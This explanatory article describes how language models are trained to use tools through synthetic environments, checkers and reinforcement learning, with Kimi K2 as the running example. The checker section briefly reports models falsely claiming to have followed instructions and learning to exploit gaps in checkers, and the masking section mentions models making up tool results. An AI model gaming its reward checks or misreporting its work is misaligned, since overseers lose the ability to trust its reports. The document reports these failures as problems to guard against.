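# Training language models in tool-use environments, and the long unattended runs that followed

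## Tool calls, chains of thought and reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece, or token, at a time. By itself it can describe how to repair a program, but it can't run the program to check the repair. Developers therefore let models make tool calls, which are structured requests to run something outside the model, such as a web search or a shell command. The results come back to the model as text. Since about 2024, developers have increasingly had models use tools during training as well. The model attempts a task with its tools, a checker (a program, a test suite or another model) scores the outcome, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

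The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model for tool use, on 11 July 2025, according to the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis. In its announcement, *Kimi K2*, Moonshot called it "a reflex-grade model without long thinking". K2 answered without first writing a long chain of thought, the text in which many leading models of the time worked through a problem. In Moonshot's showcase examples, K2 analysed salary data with 16 calls to a Python interpreter and planned a concert trip with 17 calls to search, calendar, email, flight and restaurant tools.

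Within four months the numbers were much larger. K2 Thinking, a successor that does write long chains of thought, came out on 6 November 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. Moonshot AI says in *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* that the model can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human intervention. At the launch of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, the company's president, Greg Brockman, had already said that o3 once made 600 tool calls in a row on a hard task, as Buntz (2025) reported in *OpenAI releases o3, a model that tops 99% of human competitors*. By July 2026 Moonshot was training Kimi K3 on attempts that could each span thousands of calls, as Nathan Lambert describes in the lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*.

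K2 stood out for doing well on tool-use tests without a thinking mode. This suggested that a model might learn to reason simply by acting and collecting rewards, without worked examples of step-by-step thought. Whether that is true depends a good deal on how these models operate and on what "without chain-of-thought" means.

### The agent loop

A working agent consists of a model, tools and a harness. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls, manages the text it receives and determines when the model stops. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe the harness as code that loops through reasoning, acting and observing without a person guiding it. Lambert fits the basic loop into fewer than twenty lines of Python.

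Suppose a developer points a model at an accounting program and asks it to fix a failing test. The run might go like this:

1. The model writes that it needs to see the error, and requests the command that runs the tests. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's context: the total for January is too low.
2. The model requests the file that computes monthly totals. The harness returns the code, in which a loop stops one day before the end of the month.
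3. The model requests an edit that extends the loop by a day. The harness makes the change and confirms it.
4. The model requests the tests again. January is now right, but the test for the yearly total, which passed before, fails.
5. The model opens the yearly code and finds that someone had long ago patched over the same bug by adding each month's last day separately, so the program now counts those days twice. It removes the patch and reruns the tests, which all pass. Then it writes a short summary with no tool call in it, and the harness takes the missing call as the signal to stop.

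Step 4 shows why the loop is needed. A model that wrote its repair in one go would have fixed January but broken the yearly total, with no way to find out. The model only produces text. On each pass, it receives the record so far (the instruction, its own earlier text, the calls and the results) and generates the next piece. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory. It grows with every call, which becomes a problem in long runs.

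Real repairs take more steps than this one. In OpenAI's launch demonstration, o3 listed the files in a project, opened one, worked out the order in which Python looks up inherited methods, applied a patch and ran the unit tests. According to Buntz, o3 averaged 37 shell interactions per repair on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects, and some repairs needed more than 100.

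### ReAct and the place of written thoughts

The practice of mixing written thoughts with actions goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Before that, research on models that reason in text had mostly been separate from research on models that act. An agent picks its next action from some set A, given everything in its context. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, so the agent can also choose to write a sentence. Such a thought only adds text to the context from which the model generates its next action. It doesn't change anything in the outside world or return a result.

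Yao and colleagues ran their main experiments on Google's PaLM-540B without further training. They gave the model a few hand-written trajectories as examples and let it search Wikipedia. They also ran a version with the thoughts removed from the examples, leaving only actions and results. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, the full version answered 27.4% correctly and the actions-only version 25.7%. On Fever, a fact-checking test, the figures were 60.9% and 58.9%. These differences are small, and on HotpotQA both versions did worse than the same model answering without tools (28.7%).

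*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed *ReAct*'s gains on AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. It also found that changes as slight as swapping in synonyms could upset the results. The early experiments are therefore poor evidence that written thoughts make a prompted model act better. Even so, Lambert says every modern agent still uses the ReAct loop, and one result in the original paper hints at why. With smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct prompting was the worst of four methods, but ReAct became the best after Yao and colleagues trained those models on 3,000 successful trajectories, which suggests that models have to learn to reason between actions.

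### Imitating examples and reinforcing attempts

The two main ways to train a language model to use tools are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trace a progression from prompting to supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, and expect production systems to combine all three.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example trajectories and adjust the model to assign a higher probability to the text in them. This works well for teaching basics such as how to format a call, which tool suits which request, and what a sensible sequence of calls looks like. But the model is learning from runs it didn't produce, so if the examples don't include the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, it gets no practice at recovering from them. Hu and colleagues name exploration, error recovery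 and adaptation over long tasks as skills that fixed examples often fail to teach.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces the trajectories itself. *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's technical report, describes Moonshot's version, in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose the model tries to fix the accounting program eight times and two attempts pass the tests. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. Training makes the two successes, each 0.75 above the average, more likely, and the six failures, each 0.25 below it, somewhat less likely. If all eight had passed or all eight had failed, every difference would be zero and the comparison would favour no attempt. That is a reason to pick tasks of moderate difficulty, as Moonshot did for its mathematics, science and logic problems.

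Nobody specifies which steps the model should take. If it tended to rerun the whole test suite before finishing its successful attempts, training strengthens that habit, even though no instruction mentioned it. Ananya Kumar, an OpenAI researcher, said that o3 "just organically learns to do these things," referring to how it simplifies its own code and double-checks its results. The remark was made at a product launch, which is a reason to trust it slightly less.

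*Beyond Pipelines* (2025), another survey, describes the contrast in terms of causal inference. A model that learns from recorded examples sees what tends to follow an action in situations where somebody chose to take it. The survey writes this as P(s′ | a, s), the probability of the next state s′ given action a in state s. A model that acts for itself learns P(s′ | do(a), s), which describes what follows when it takes the action. The two can differ a lot. For example, experienced engineers usually delete a database table only when they know it is safe, so deletions look harmless in a log of their work. A model that tries deleting tables in a practice environment will soon see deletions that cause damage.

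In practice the methods are less distinct than this suggests. Moonshot first fine-tuned K2 on synthetic tool-use trajectories, then applied reinforcement learning. According to *Born To Be Agentic*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, other models played the agents in those trajectories and a judging model discarded the failures. Selecting for success already resembles reward, and the *Kimi K2* report compares it to rejection sampling, which means generating many attempts and keeping the good ones. But the model learns nothing from discarded failures, whereas in reinforcement learning a failed attempt discourages the behavior that led to it. If the models that supplied the examples wrote out their thinking, K2 could also have learned to reason by copying them.

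### What "without chain-of-thought" can mean

*Born To Be Agentic* says that the K2 models "are not trained for chain-of-thought reasoning". Moonshot's phrase was "without long thinking". The two phrases sound similar but mean different things, and readers can easily read a third claim into both.

One possible meaning is that the training data contained no written step-by-step solutions for the model to imitate. This is hard to establish from outside, because it requires inspecting the fine-tuning set and tracing the origin of every response in it. On a strict reading, it also requires checking the pre-training text, since the web is full of worked solutions. The published evidence on K2 suggests that its training did include such examples. Moonshot used its earlier model K1.5 and several in-house expert models to write candidate responses for fine-tuning, and the *Kimi K2* report describes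 the tool-use data as teaching "multi-step, interactive reasoning".

Another is that the model runs with no thinking mode, the setting in which a model writes a long chain of thought before or between its actions. This describes how people use the model, and anyone can check it. It holds for K2. Moonshot tested K2 and all its rivals in non-thinking mode, with a cap of 8,192 output tokens on nearly every test. That cap still leaves room for several thousand words, enough to work through a problem in an ordinary answer.

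The phrase can also mean that the model writes no reasoning and goes from each result straight to the next call. Reading the trajectories shows whether it does. *ReAct* used actions-only prompts to produce this behaviour, and PaLM scored only about two points lower on the question-answering tests than it did with prompts that included reasoning. K2 does not behave this way. Moonshot AI says that on hard reasoning tasks the model "may generate excessive tokens", sometimes so many that the output is cut off. During reinforcement learning, the company also set a token budget for each type of task and penalised responses that exceeded it, because this kind of training tends to make responses longer.

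So K2 lacks a thinking mode, produces long written answers, and probably learned from at least some examples of reasoning. Evidence for any one of these claims is of little use in judging the other two. OpenAI, by contrast, trained o3 specifically to produce written reasoning, through large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The model calls its tools from inside those chains.

### Four ways to measure a long run

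The word "long" is similarly ambiguous. Developers measure the length of a run by the number of sequential tool calls, elapsed time, tokens, or the time a human would need for the same task, and people often treat these measures as interchangeable.

Tool calls are the easiest to count, but one call may list the contents of a folder while another starts a simulation that takes all night. The count also depends on limits set in the harness. When Moonshot tested K2 Thinking, it allowed 120 steps on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, with up to 48,000 reasoning tokens per step. On web-search tasks it allowed 300 steps with up to 24,000 reasoning tokens each. The web-search tasks therefore had 2.5 times as many steps available but only 25% more reasoning tokens in total, about 7.2 million compared with 5.8 million.

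How long a model takes to finish a task depends heavily on the system running it. OpenAI said in September 2025 that GPT-5-Codex had worked independently for more than seven hours at a time (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and soon afterwards that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked on one task for more than 24 hours, according to The Decoder. But Artificial Analysis (2025) measured K2 Thinking at about 8 tokens per second on Moonshot's standard service and about 50 on its faster one, so the same million tokens would take roughly 35 hours on the first and under 6 on the second. Running time also depends on how much work is done in parallel. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* describes a later model that splits a job among several copies working at once, which cut running time by 80% in the company's internal tests.

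Token counts are a closer measure of the computation used. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) gave one of OpenAI's coding models an empty project and asked it to build a design tool. The run lasted about 25 hours, used about 13 million tokens and produced about 30,000 lines of code. However, a wasteful run can use as many tokens and produce as many lines of code as a productive one.

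Human time measures the task and does not directly measure how long the machine worked. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR, the research group that developed the measure, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it is not the length of time an agent can act on its own. METR (2026) lists this confusion first among common misreadings. OpenAI ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for over 24 hours, but the model's 50% time horizon in METR's evaluation was 2 hours 42 minutes. A model's running time can also be much shorter than the human time for the task. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251, and estimated that an engineer without AI help would need between 2 and 17 weeks.

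Unlike the other measures, human time also depends on how a task's steps are connected. METR counts a task as long only if later steps depend on what earlier ones found, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent that looks up the addresses of 300 companies, one after another, matches K2 Thinking's record for tool calls, but by METR's rule it has done a task of a minute or two 300 times.

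## How a tool-use training environment is built

A model that learns from its own attempts needs an environment to make them in. Learning to handle orders in an online shop, for example, takes thousands of attempts, many of them bad, and no real shop would accept that. Developers instead build an environment that consists of an imitation shop (with its own tools, stock and customers), a supply of tasks, and a checker that scores each attempt.

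### The parts of an environment

The tools determine what the model can do. For *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write 64 imitation apps in Python, for purposes such as shopping, music and finance. The median app has 144 tools. Some, such as product search, only read data, and others, such as placing an order, change it. The model doesn't see all the tools at the start, so it has to list the apps, list the tools in one of them, and read the documentation for those it wants.

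The tools act on a state, meaning everything that persists from one call to the next. In the imitation shop, the state is a database of products, customers, carts and orders. If the model puts a mug in the cart, the mug has to be there at the checkout. In a coding environment, the state is roughly a whole computer, with edited files, installed packages and running services. Each attempt needs its own copy of the starting state, because otherwise a bug fixed in the first attempt would already be fixed when the second began.

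A task consists of an instruction and a starting state in which the instruction makes sense. For "buy a red mug", the database must contain a red mug and a customer with an account. Szot and colleagues then add unrelated records, so that the model has to search. Gemini also writes a checker, which inspects the database and returns pass or fail, and a program that solves the task. A task survives only if

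v(s₀) = 0 and v(π*(s₀)) = 1,

where v is the checker, s₀ is the starting state and π*(s₀) is the state after the solution program has run. The first condition removes tasks that would pass before the model had done anything. The second removes tasks where the known solution fails. These are sensible filters, but a checker that accepts a mug of any colour satisfies both. And since one model writes the instruction, the checker and the solution, it can misread the instruction the same way in all three.

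Some environments also include a user, played by another language model. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, removed details from the agent's instructions and gave them to the simulated user. In one example, the agent is told only that a checkout service is returning errors again. The user knows that version 2.1 has just gone live and that the server ran out of memory, but mentions this only if the agent asks. With complete instructions, nearly every attempt would follow the same steps and earn the same reward, so there would be almost no differences between attempts to train on.

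### Kimi K2's pipeline

Moonshot built its tool-use data from many more tools than Szot and colleagues did. According to *Kimi K2*, the company collected over 3,000 real tools from GitHub, all written for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. It then generated over 20,000 synthetic tools by splitting broad categories, such as financial trading and robot control, into particular applications and producing tools for each. Most of the tools did not have to work, because the pipeline needed only their specifications, which describe what each tool does, what inputs it takes and how it behaves.

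Moonshot next generated thousands of agents. Each combined a set of tools with a system prompt, the standing instructions that give a model its role. One might be a travel assistant with flight and calendar tools, and another a shop manager with access to the inventory. For each agent, the pipeline produced tasks ranging from simple to complex. Every task came with a rubric that set out what counted as success, what pattern of tool use to expect and where to check progress.

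The agents then attempted the tasks. Language models played users with different personalities and ways of talking, and a simulator answered the tool calls. The simulator kept track of state, so a flight the agent booked stayed booked. It also added controlled randomness, so some calls partly failed or returned odd results, which gave the agents errors to recover from. *ASTRA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar simulator for part of its training data and made 20% of the simulated calls fail.

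The judging model used the rubrics to discard the failures, and the pipeline yielded tens of thousands of examples. The Kimi Team acknowledges that simulation has limited fidelity, and it added real sandboxes for coding tasks. A sandbox is an isolated computer, or part of one, where a model can run commands without affecting anything outside. The code ran in these sandboxes, and real test suites scored it.

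All of this produced data for supervised fine-tuning. The report describes reinforcement learning in a separate section, with different tasks: mathematics and logic problems, detailed instructions to follow, programming competitions, and software repairs. Moonshot made the repair tasks from GitHub issues and the code changes developers had proposed for them, and used unit tests to check the results. Its sandbox system could run over 10,000 sandboxes at once. The abstract says K2 improved during reinforcement learning "through interactions with real and synthetic environments", but the reinforcement learning section does not list the simulated tool tasks among its sources of reward. So although the 20,000 synthetic tools are good evidence of what K2 imitated, they are poor evidence that it learned to use tools by trial and error.

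### Four kinds of checker

Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of software and compare the result with the expected one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on one of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, describes how the company built tens of thousands of coding environments around such tests. To validate each environment, DeepSeek applied the project developers' own repair and kept the environment only if at least one failing test then passed and no passing test began to fail. This confirms that the tests accept one good repair, but they may still reject a different good repair or accept a bad one. In the earlier accounting example, a test suite that didn't check the yearly total would have rewarded the edit that broke it.

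For bookings, orders and support tickets, a checker can compare the final state of the database with what the task required, regardless of the steps the model took. But a check on one order may miss a second order that the model cancelled by mistake. If the task is to answer a question, the database needn't change, so checking its final state doesn't test the answer.

The environment itself can also have bugs. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a set of 1,000 environments written by GPT-5, with about 35 tools each and 10,000 tasks in total. Two other models reviewed 100 of the environments, and one flagged bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. Many of these bugs affected only unusual inputs, but the two models classified 14% and 11.5% of tasks, respectively, as impossible to finish. A model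 can do everything right in an impossible task and still fail the check, so training may discourage correct actions.

Rubrics suit work that has no single correct end state, such as an email to a customer. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment from the company Surge AI in which experts wrote the rubric criteria. A reply might have to point out, for example, that a computer's power supply is too weak for its graphics card. The reward during training is the share of criteria that the reply meets, so a reply that meets nine out of ten earns 0.9, even if the customer cared only about the tenth. When testing models, Surge requires replies to meet all the criteria. A rubric also can't penalise a mistake that its author didn't think of.

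At this scale, a judging model usually applies the rubric. Wang and colleagues had three models judge the same 100 trajectories five times each. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict 9.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 18.0% and the open-weight Qwen3.5 23.7%. These rates measure consistency rather than accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake five times. A judge may also accept false claims in the response it is grading. For instruction-following tasks, Moonshot added a separate check for responses in which the model falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. Models can learn to exploit gaps in any of these checkers.

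Wang and colleagues also tested a combined checker, giving the judging model both the trajectory and a program's comparison of the database before and after. They trained models with this checker, with the program alone and with the judge alone. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a collection of tool-calling tasks, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 55.5% after training with the judge alone, 60.0% with the program alone and 65.9% with both. The combination came first or tied for first at every model size and on every benchmark. Wang and colleagues call the judge alone the weakest option, but with the largest model, at 14 billion parameters, it did slightly better than the program on all three benchmarks. The combined judge cost about $1.80 per training step, which covered up to 1,024 attempts.

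### From verdict to reward

Agent World Model converts the verdict into a reward of 1.0 if the model completed the task, 0.1 if it partly completed it, and 0 otherwise. Every action in the attempt receives the same reward. If the model writes a malformed tool call, that call receives −1.0 and the attempt ends immediately, which also saves compute.

The penalty seems to have lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on one BFCL category, from 76.4% to 70.8%. That category includes questions where the model should not call a tool. Wang and colleagues suspect that the format rule caused the drop, because it always encourages tool use and penalises refusals.

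In *ASTRA*, the reward also depends on how many calls the model makes. If a task has n parts and the model solves m of them with c calls, then recall is r = m/n, precision is p = m/c, and the reward is 2pr/(p + r). Solving all of a four-part task with four calls gives a reward of 1. Solving all of it with eight calls gives 0.67, as does solving only two parts with two calls. When Tian and colleagues rewarded recall alone, the model made more and more calls until training collapsed. When they rewarded precision alone, the model tended to avoid calling tools, and training collapsed again. The reward rule therefore partly determines how long a run is, and a long run may simply reflect a rule that did not penalize extra calls.

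Lyu and colleagues added prohibitions to tasks. For example, a database-repair task might forbid rebooting the system, and a model that rebooted it anyway received no reward, even if it got everything else right.

### Whether the skills carry over

A model trained in a simulated shop might learn to use tools in general or only the tools in that shop. To find out which, four projects each trained a model in their own environments and tested it on benchmarks with different tools. The table gives success rates before and after training, in percent. τ²-Bench contains simulated customer-service conversations, ACEBench contains other multi-step tool tasks, and MCP-Universe contains tasks with real MCP tools. Toolathlon has 108 long tasks across 32 applications.

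| Training environments | Base model | τ²-Bench | BFCL | Other test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corecraft | GLM 4.6 | 68.7 → 76.1 (retail) | 91.0 → 95.5 (parallel calls) | Toolathlon: 18.8 → 25.6 |
| Mock Worlds | Qwen3-8B | 32.5 → 57.2 (retail) | 28.1 → 42.6 (multi-turn) | – |
| ASTRA | Qwen3-14B | 44.6 → 57.7 (retail and telecom) | 44.5 → 58.1 (multi-turn) | ACEBench: 51.7 → 69.0 |
| Agent World Model | Qwen3-8B | 26.4 → 33.5 (all) | 53.8 → 65.9 (all) | MCP-Universe: 6.7 → 11.2 |

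The rows are not a ranking, because the projects used different parts of the benchmarks and different settings. For example, Qwen3-8B's starting score on multi-turn BFCL tasks was 28.1% for Lyu and colleagues, who ran it without its thinking mode, and 43.9% for Wang and colleagues, who used it as a thinking model. But every row shows a gain on tasks outside training, which is hard to explain if the models had only memorised their environments.

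Corecraft is the narrowest of the four. It simulates the customer support desk of a fictional seller of computer parts, with 23 tools and over 2,500 linked records, such as customers, orders and warranties. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, in one pass through 1,000 tasks. Its pass rate on held-out tasks from the same shop rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved on τ²-Bench, which is not very surprising because that test involves customer service for a retailer too. Toolathlon's tasks are less similar to the training tasks, and include grading coursework and managing servers. The number that the model solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19. The researchers credit realistic workflows and expert rubrics, but they didn't train a comparison model in a less realistic version, which they list as future work. The experiment therefore shows that a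 single environment can teach skills that carry over, but not whether realism was the reason.

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* uses almost entirely synthetic environments. Lyu and colleagues generated 15,096 tasks, each with about four tools of its own, and used a language model to invent every tool response. They kept a list of earlier calls and answers for each task so that equivalent calls would get consistent replies. The gains are large, but some came from about 4,000 mathematics and search problems that were also in the training. With those problems alone, the model reached 37.9% on BFCL, which accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement. On τ²-Bench's retail tasks, the same problems raised its score only from 32.5% to 38.2%. Adding synthetic tasks with no details missing gave a score of 35.3%, while adding tasks with details missing gave 57.2%. The improvement apparently came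 from practice at asking the user for those details, which is also a large part of what τ²-Bench tests.

*ASTRA* lets us separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. Tian and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on trajectories that used both real and simulated tools. They then applied reinforcement learning in Python environments where a program could check each intermediate answer. On BFCL, fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 44.5% to 48.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 58.1%. On ACEBench, nearly all of the gain came from fine-tuning. On BFCL tasks where a needed tool is missing, the score fell from 39.5% to 25.5% after fine-tuning, then rose to 56.0% after reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the researchers mixed irrelevant tools into each task, so the model had to practise ignoring them. Training without these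 extra tools gave the worst results of the versions they tried. Scores on competition mathematics hardly changed, so learning to use tools didn't weaken that kind of reasoning.

Agent World Model gives a reason for caution about long runs, because training helped less on tasks that needed more calls. Wang and colleagues sorted the BFCL tasks by the number of calls they needed, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose by 26.7 percentage points on the easiest group, 15.3 on the middle group and 1.1 on the hardest. On τ²-Bench, the gain shrank less, from 9.3 points to 4.5. Training attempts were also short, with a limit of 20 turns in this project, 16 in Mock Worlds and 32 in ASTRA. On Toolathlon, the trained Corecraft model took an average of 33 turns per task. These results are decent evidence of transfer to tasks with up to a few dozen calls, but little evidence about the hundreds of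 calls that K2 Thinking can make.

### Simulated and real environments

The obvious argument for simulation is cost. Wang and colleagues spent about $57 on model fees for every 100 environments. Real services are awkward to train on even when they are cheap. In *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built local tools in Python because online tools limit how often a program may call them and sometimes go down, which disrupts training. Many services have no public interface, and a model's mistakes on those that do may affect real people.

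The argument against simulation is that the model may learn the behaviour of something that doesn't exist. The problem is most serious when a language model invents the tool responses. *EnvFactory* (2026), which describes another system for generating environments, warns that invented responses make it difficult for training to carry over to real use. Wang and colleagues tested this by training models on the same tasks and tools in two environments, one run by program code and the other simulated by GPT-5. The models trained in the code environment did better at all three sizes and on all three benchmarks. On BFCL, the 8-billion-parameter model trained in the GPT-5 environment scored slightly lower than it had before training (52.5% compared with 53.8%).

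Lyu and colleagues nevertheless got good results from invented responses. Their list of earlier answers may have made the difference, since it addresses the inconsistency that makes such simulators unreliable. The simulator's strength probably doesn't explain the results, because replacing it with a model about eight times larger brought no improvement. The two projects differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show the cause.

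Variety seems to matter more than the number of tasks, at least in synthetic environments. Training on only 10 of the Agent World Model environments made a 4-billion-parameter model considerably worse, but training on 100 improved it, and training on 526 improved it further. Szot and colleagues trained 849 models on different selections from 458,752 tasks and found that, as the budget grows, new tools and new databases help more than new tasks for the same tools. They used only supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning would have cost too much, so the finding may not hold for reinforcement learning. Corecraft doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because one environment was enough to improve GLM 4.6. That environment was richer and the model was far larger. Either difference could explain the result, and no one has yet tested them separately.

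Large developers use real tools where they can. The reinforcement learning tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2 included 50,275 for web search, 24,667 for repairing software, 5,908 for solving problems by running code, and 4,417 general tasks in 1,827 synthetic environments. About 95% of the tasks therefore involved real search engines, code or programming notebooks. But DeepSeek took the instructions from the internet or generated them, and used none from actual user requests.

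For the synthetic 5%, DeepSeek looked for tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. The second day's budget for meals and tickets depends on the price of that night's hotel. Finding a plan that meets all the constraints takes a lot of searching, but a short program can check a finished plan. DeepSeek discarded any task that its model failed to solve in 100 attempts.

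Software is a special case because a copy of a program works just like the original and often comes with tests. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi trained a model with reinforcement learning on over 100,000 coding tasks. The model also improved at other kinds of agent task and at mathematics, a further sign that training in one domain can help in others.

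Real sandboxes have also become much easier to run in bulk. Moonshot reported running 10,000 at once for K2 in 2025, and the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives the same number for agents that operate phones, desktops and browsers. DeepSeek now runs over 380,000 at once on a cluster of about 160 machines, and about 3 million a day, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). This density is possible because a sandbox spends much of its time waiting for the model to generate the next action. Its processor can serve other sandboxes in the meantime, but its files and memory have to stay as they were, because later calls depend on them. Scale is therefore no longer much of a reason to simulate coding environments. But outsiders can't simply copy an airline's booking system or a company's support desk, so for those developers still have to choose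 between a cheap imitation and an expensive one.

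## How a model learns from long sequences of tool calls

In each training step, the model makes a group of attempts at one task, the environment scores each attempt, and the training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the model slightly. Training repeats this step many times, whether an attempt contains two tool calls or two hundred. This keeps the method simple but causes problems on long tasks, because one final score gives very little information about any particular call.

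### One training step

Of the eight attempts at the accounting program, two pass and earn 1, and six fail and earn 0. They all start from the same model and the same files, but the model picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts soon diverge. One reads the failing test first, while another edits the wrong file.

After scoring the attempts, the training program converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each attempt did than its group. The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of DeepSeek's work on mathematics in 2024. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, apply it to whole trajectories. If a group has G attempts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of attempt i is

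Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G),

where std is the standard deviation. In the example the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The division makes rare results count for more. If only one attempt in eight had passed, it would have received +2.65, and if only one had failed, it would have received −2.65.

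Every token that the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Cheng, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks*, write out the rest of the calculation. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the model that generated the attempt. Training maximises the average over these tokens of

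min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â),

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits and ε is a small number. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 10%. If the attempt succeeded, training raises that probability, but there is no further gain once it reaches 12%. If the attempt failed, training lowers it, and there is no further gain below 8%. Eight attempts are a small sample, so it makes sense to limit how far one group can move the model. A separate term penalises the model for drifting too far from a fixed reference version.

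A trajectory also contains a lot of text that the model didn't write, such as the instruction, file contents and error messages. The model needs this text to choose its next call, but the training program leaves it out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Wolfe's overview *Agentic RL* describes the usual method, which is to multiply each token's loss by 1 if the model generated the token and by 0 otherwise. Without this mask, a successful attempt would train the model to predict the test output as well as to request the test, and a model that could predict test output well might start making up results. A failed attempt would train the model to assign a lower probability to the tool's real output, even though the output was accurate and the model hadn't chosen it.

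The program also needs an exact record of the tokens the model generated. Some systems save an attempt as chat messages and convert these back into tokens later. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so training may use tokens the model never generated. Agent-R1, one of the frameworks Wolfe covers, avoids this by storing the original tokens from each step.

### Why difficulty matters

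When all eight attempts in a group fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even though generating it takes as much compute as any other. If the model's success rate on a problem is p, a group of eight contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is about 90% at a success rate of 25%, but only about 8% at a success rate of 1%. Moonshot chose its moderately difficult problems by first running the fine-tuned model on each candidate.

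In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed how much the difficulty of training tasks can matter. They used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary that must meet a budget and other constraints. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 tasks each. The copy trained only on hard tasks solved 25.9% of the test tasks, compared with 45.3% for easy tasks alone, 41.1% for medium tasks alone and 49.9% for a mixture. The hard-only model also satisfied all the common-sense rules, such as not inventing hotels, in only 48.4% of its plans, compared with 83.0% for the model trained on the mixture. The reward gave partial credit early in training, so partial credit doesn't fully solve the problem of tasks that are too hard.

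### Kimi K2's objective

Moonshot trained K2 with a different formula, which it had introduced with K1.5. According to *Kimi K2*, training minimises

L(θ) = E_{x∼D} [ (1/K) Σᵢ ( r(x, yᵢ) − r̄(x) − τ log( π_θ(yᵢ|x) / π_old(yᵢ|x) ) )² ].

The symbols mean the following:

- x is a problem from the training set D, and E is the average over such problems.
- y₁ to y_K are the model's K attempts at the problem, and Σᵢ adds up the terms for all of them.
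- r(x, yᵢ) is the reward for attempt i, and r̄(x) is the average reward of the K attempts.
- π_old(yᵢ|x) is the probability of attempt i under the model that generated it.
- π_θ(yᵢ|x) is its probability under the model in training, whose adjustable numbers are θ.
- τ is a positive number that controls how far the model moves.

Each squared term is zero when π_θ/π_old = exp((r − r̄)/τ), so the formula sets a target for every attempt. In the example with two successes in eight, r − r̄ is 0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. If τ were 1, the target would be about 2.1 times the old probability for each success and about 0.78 times for each failure. A larger τ brings both ratios closer to 1, so the model changes less. GRPO uses clipping to stop a token's probability from moving too far, whereas here the gradient shrinks as the attempt's probability nears its target.

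K2's formula also doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A single success in eight attempts has a weight of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for each success when four attempts pass. GRPO does divide by it, which makes the weights 2.65 and 1 and puts more emphasis on rare successes. If all attempts fail, r − r̄ is zero and the squared term is smallest when the model doesn't change, so the group can keep K2 where it is but can't improve it.

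Moonshot made three additions because it was training one model on many kinds of task at once. The first is a token budget, which cuts off and penalises overlong responses. Longer responses can help with hard reasoning, but Moonshot judged that elsewhere the benefit often doesn't justify the extra tokens. Moonshot says the budget made K2 use tokens much more efficiently, but gives no figures.

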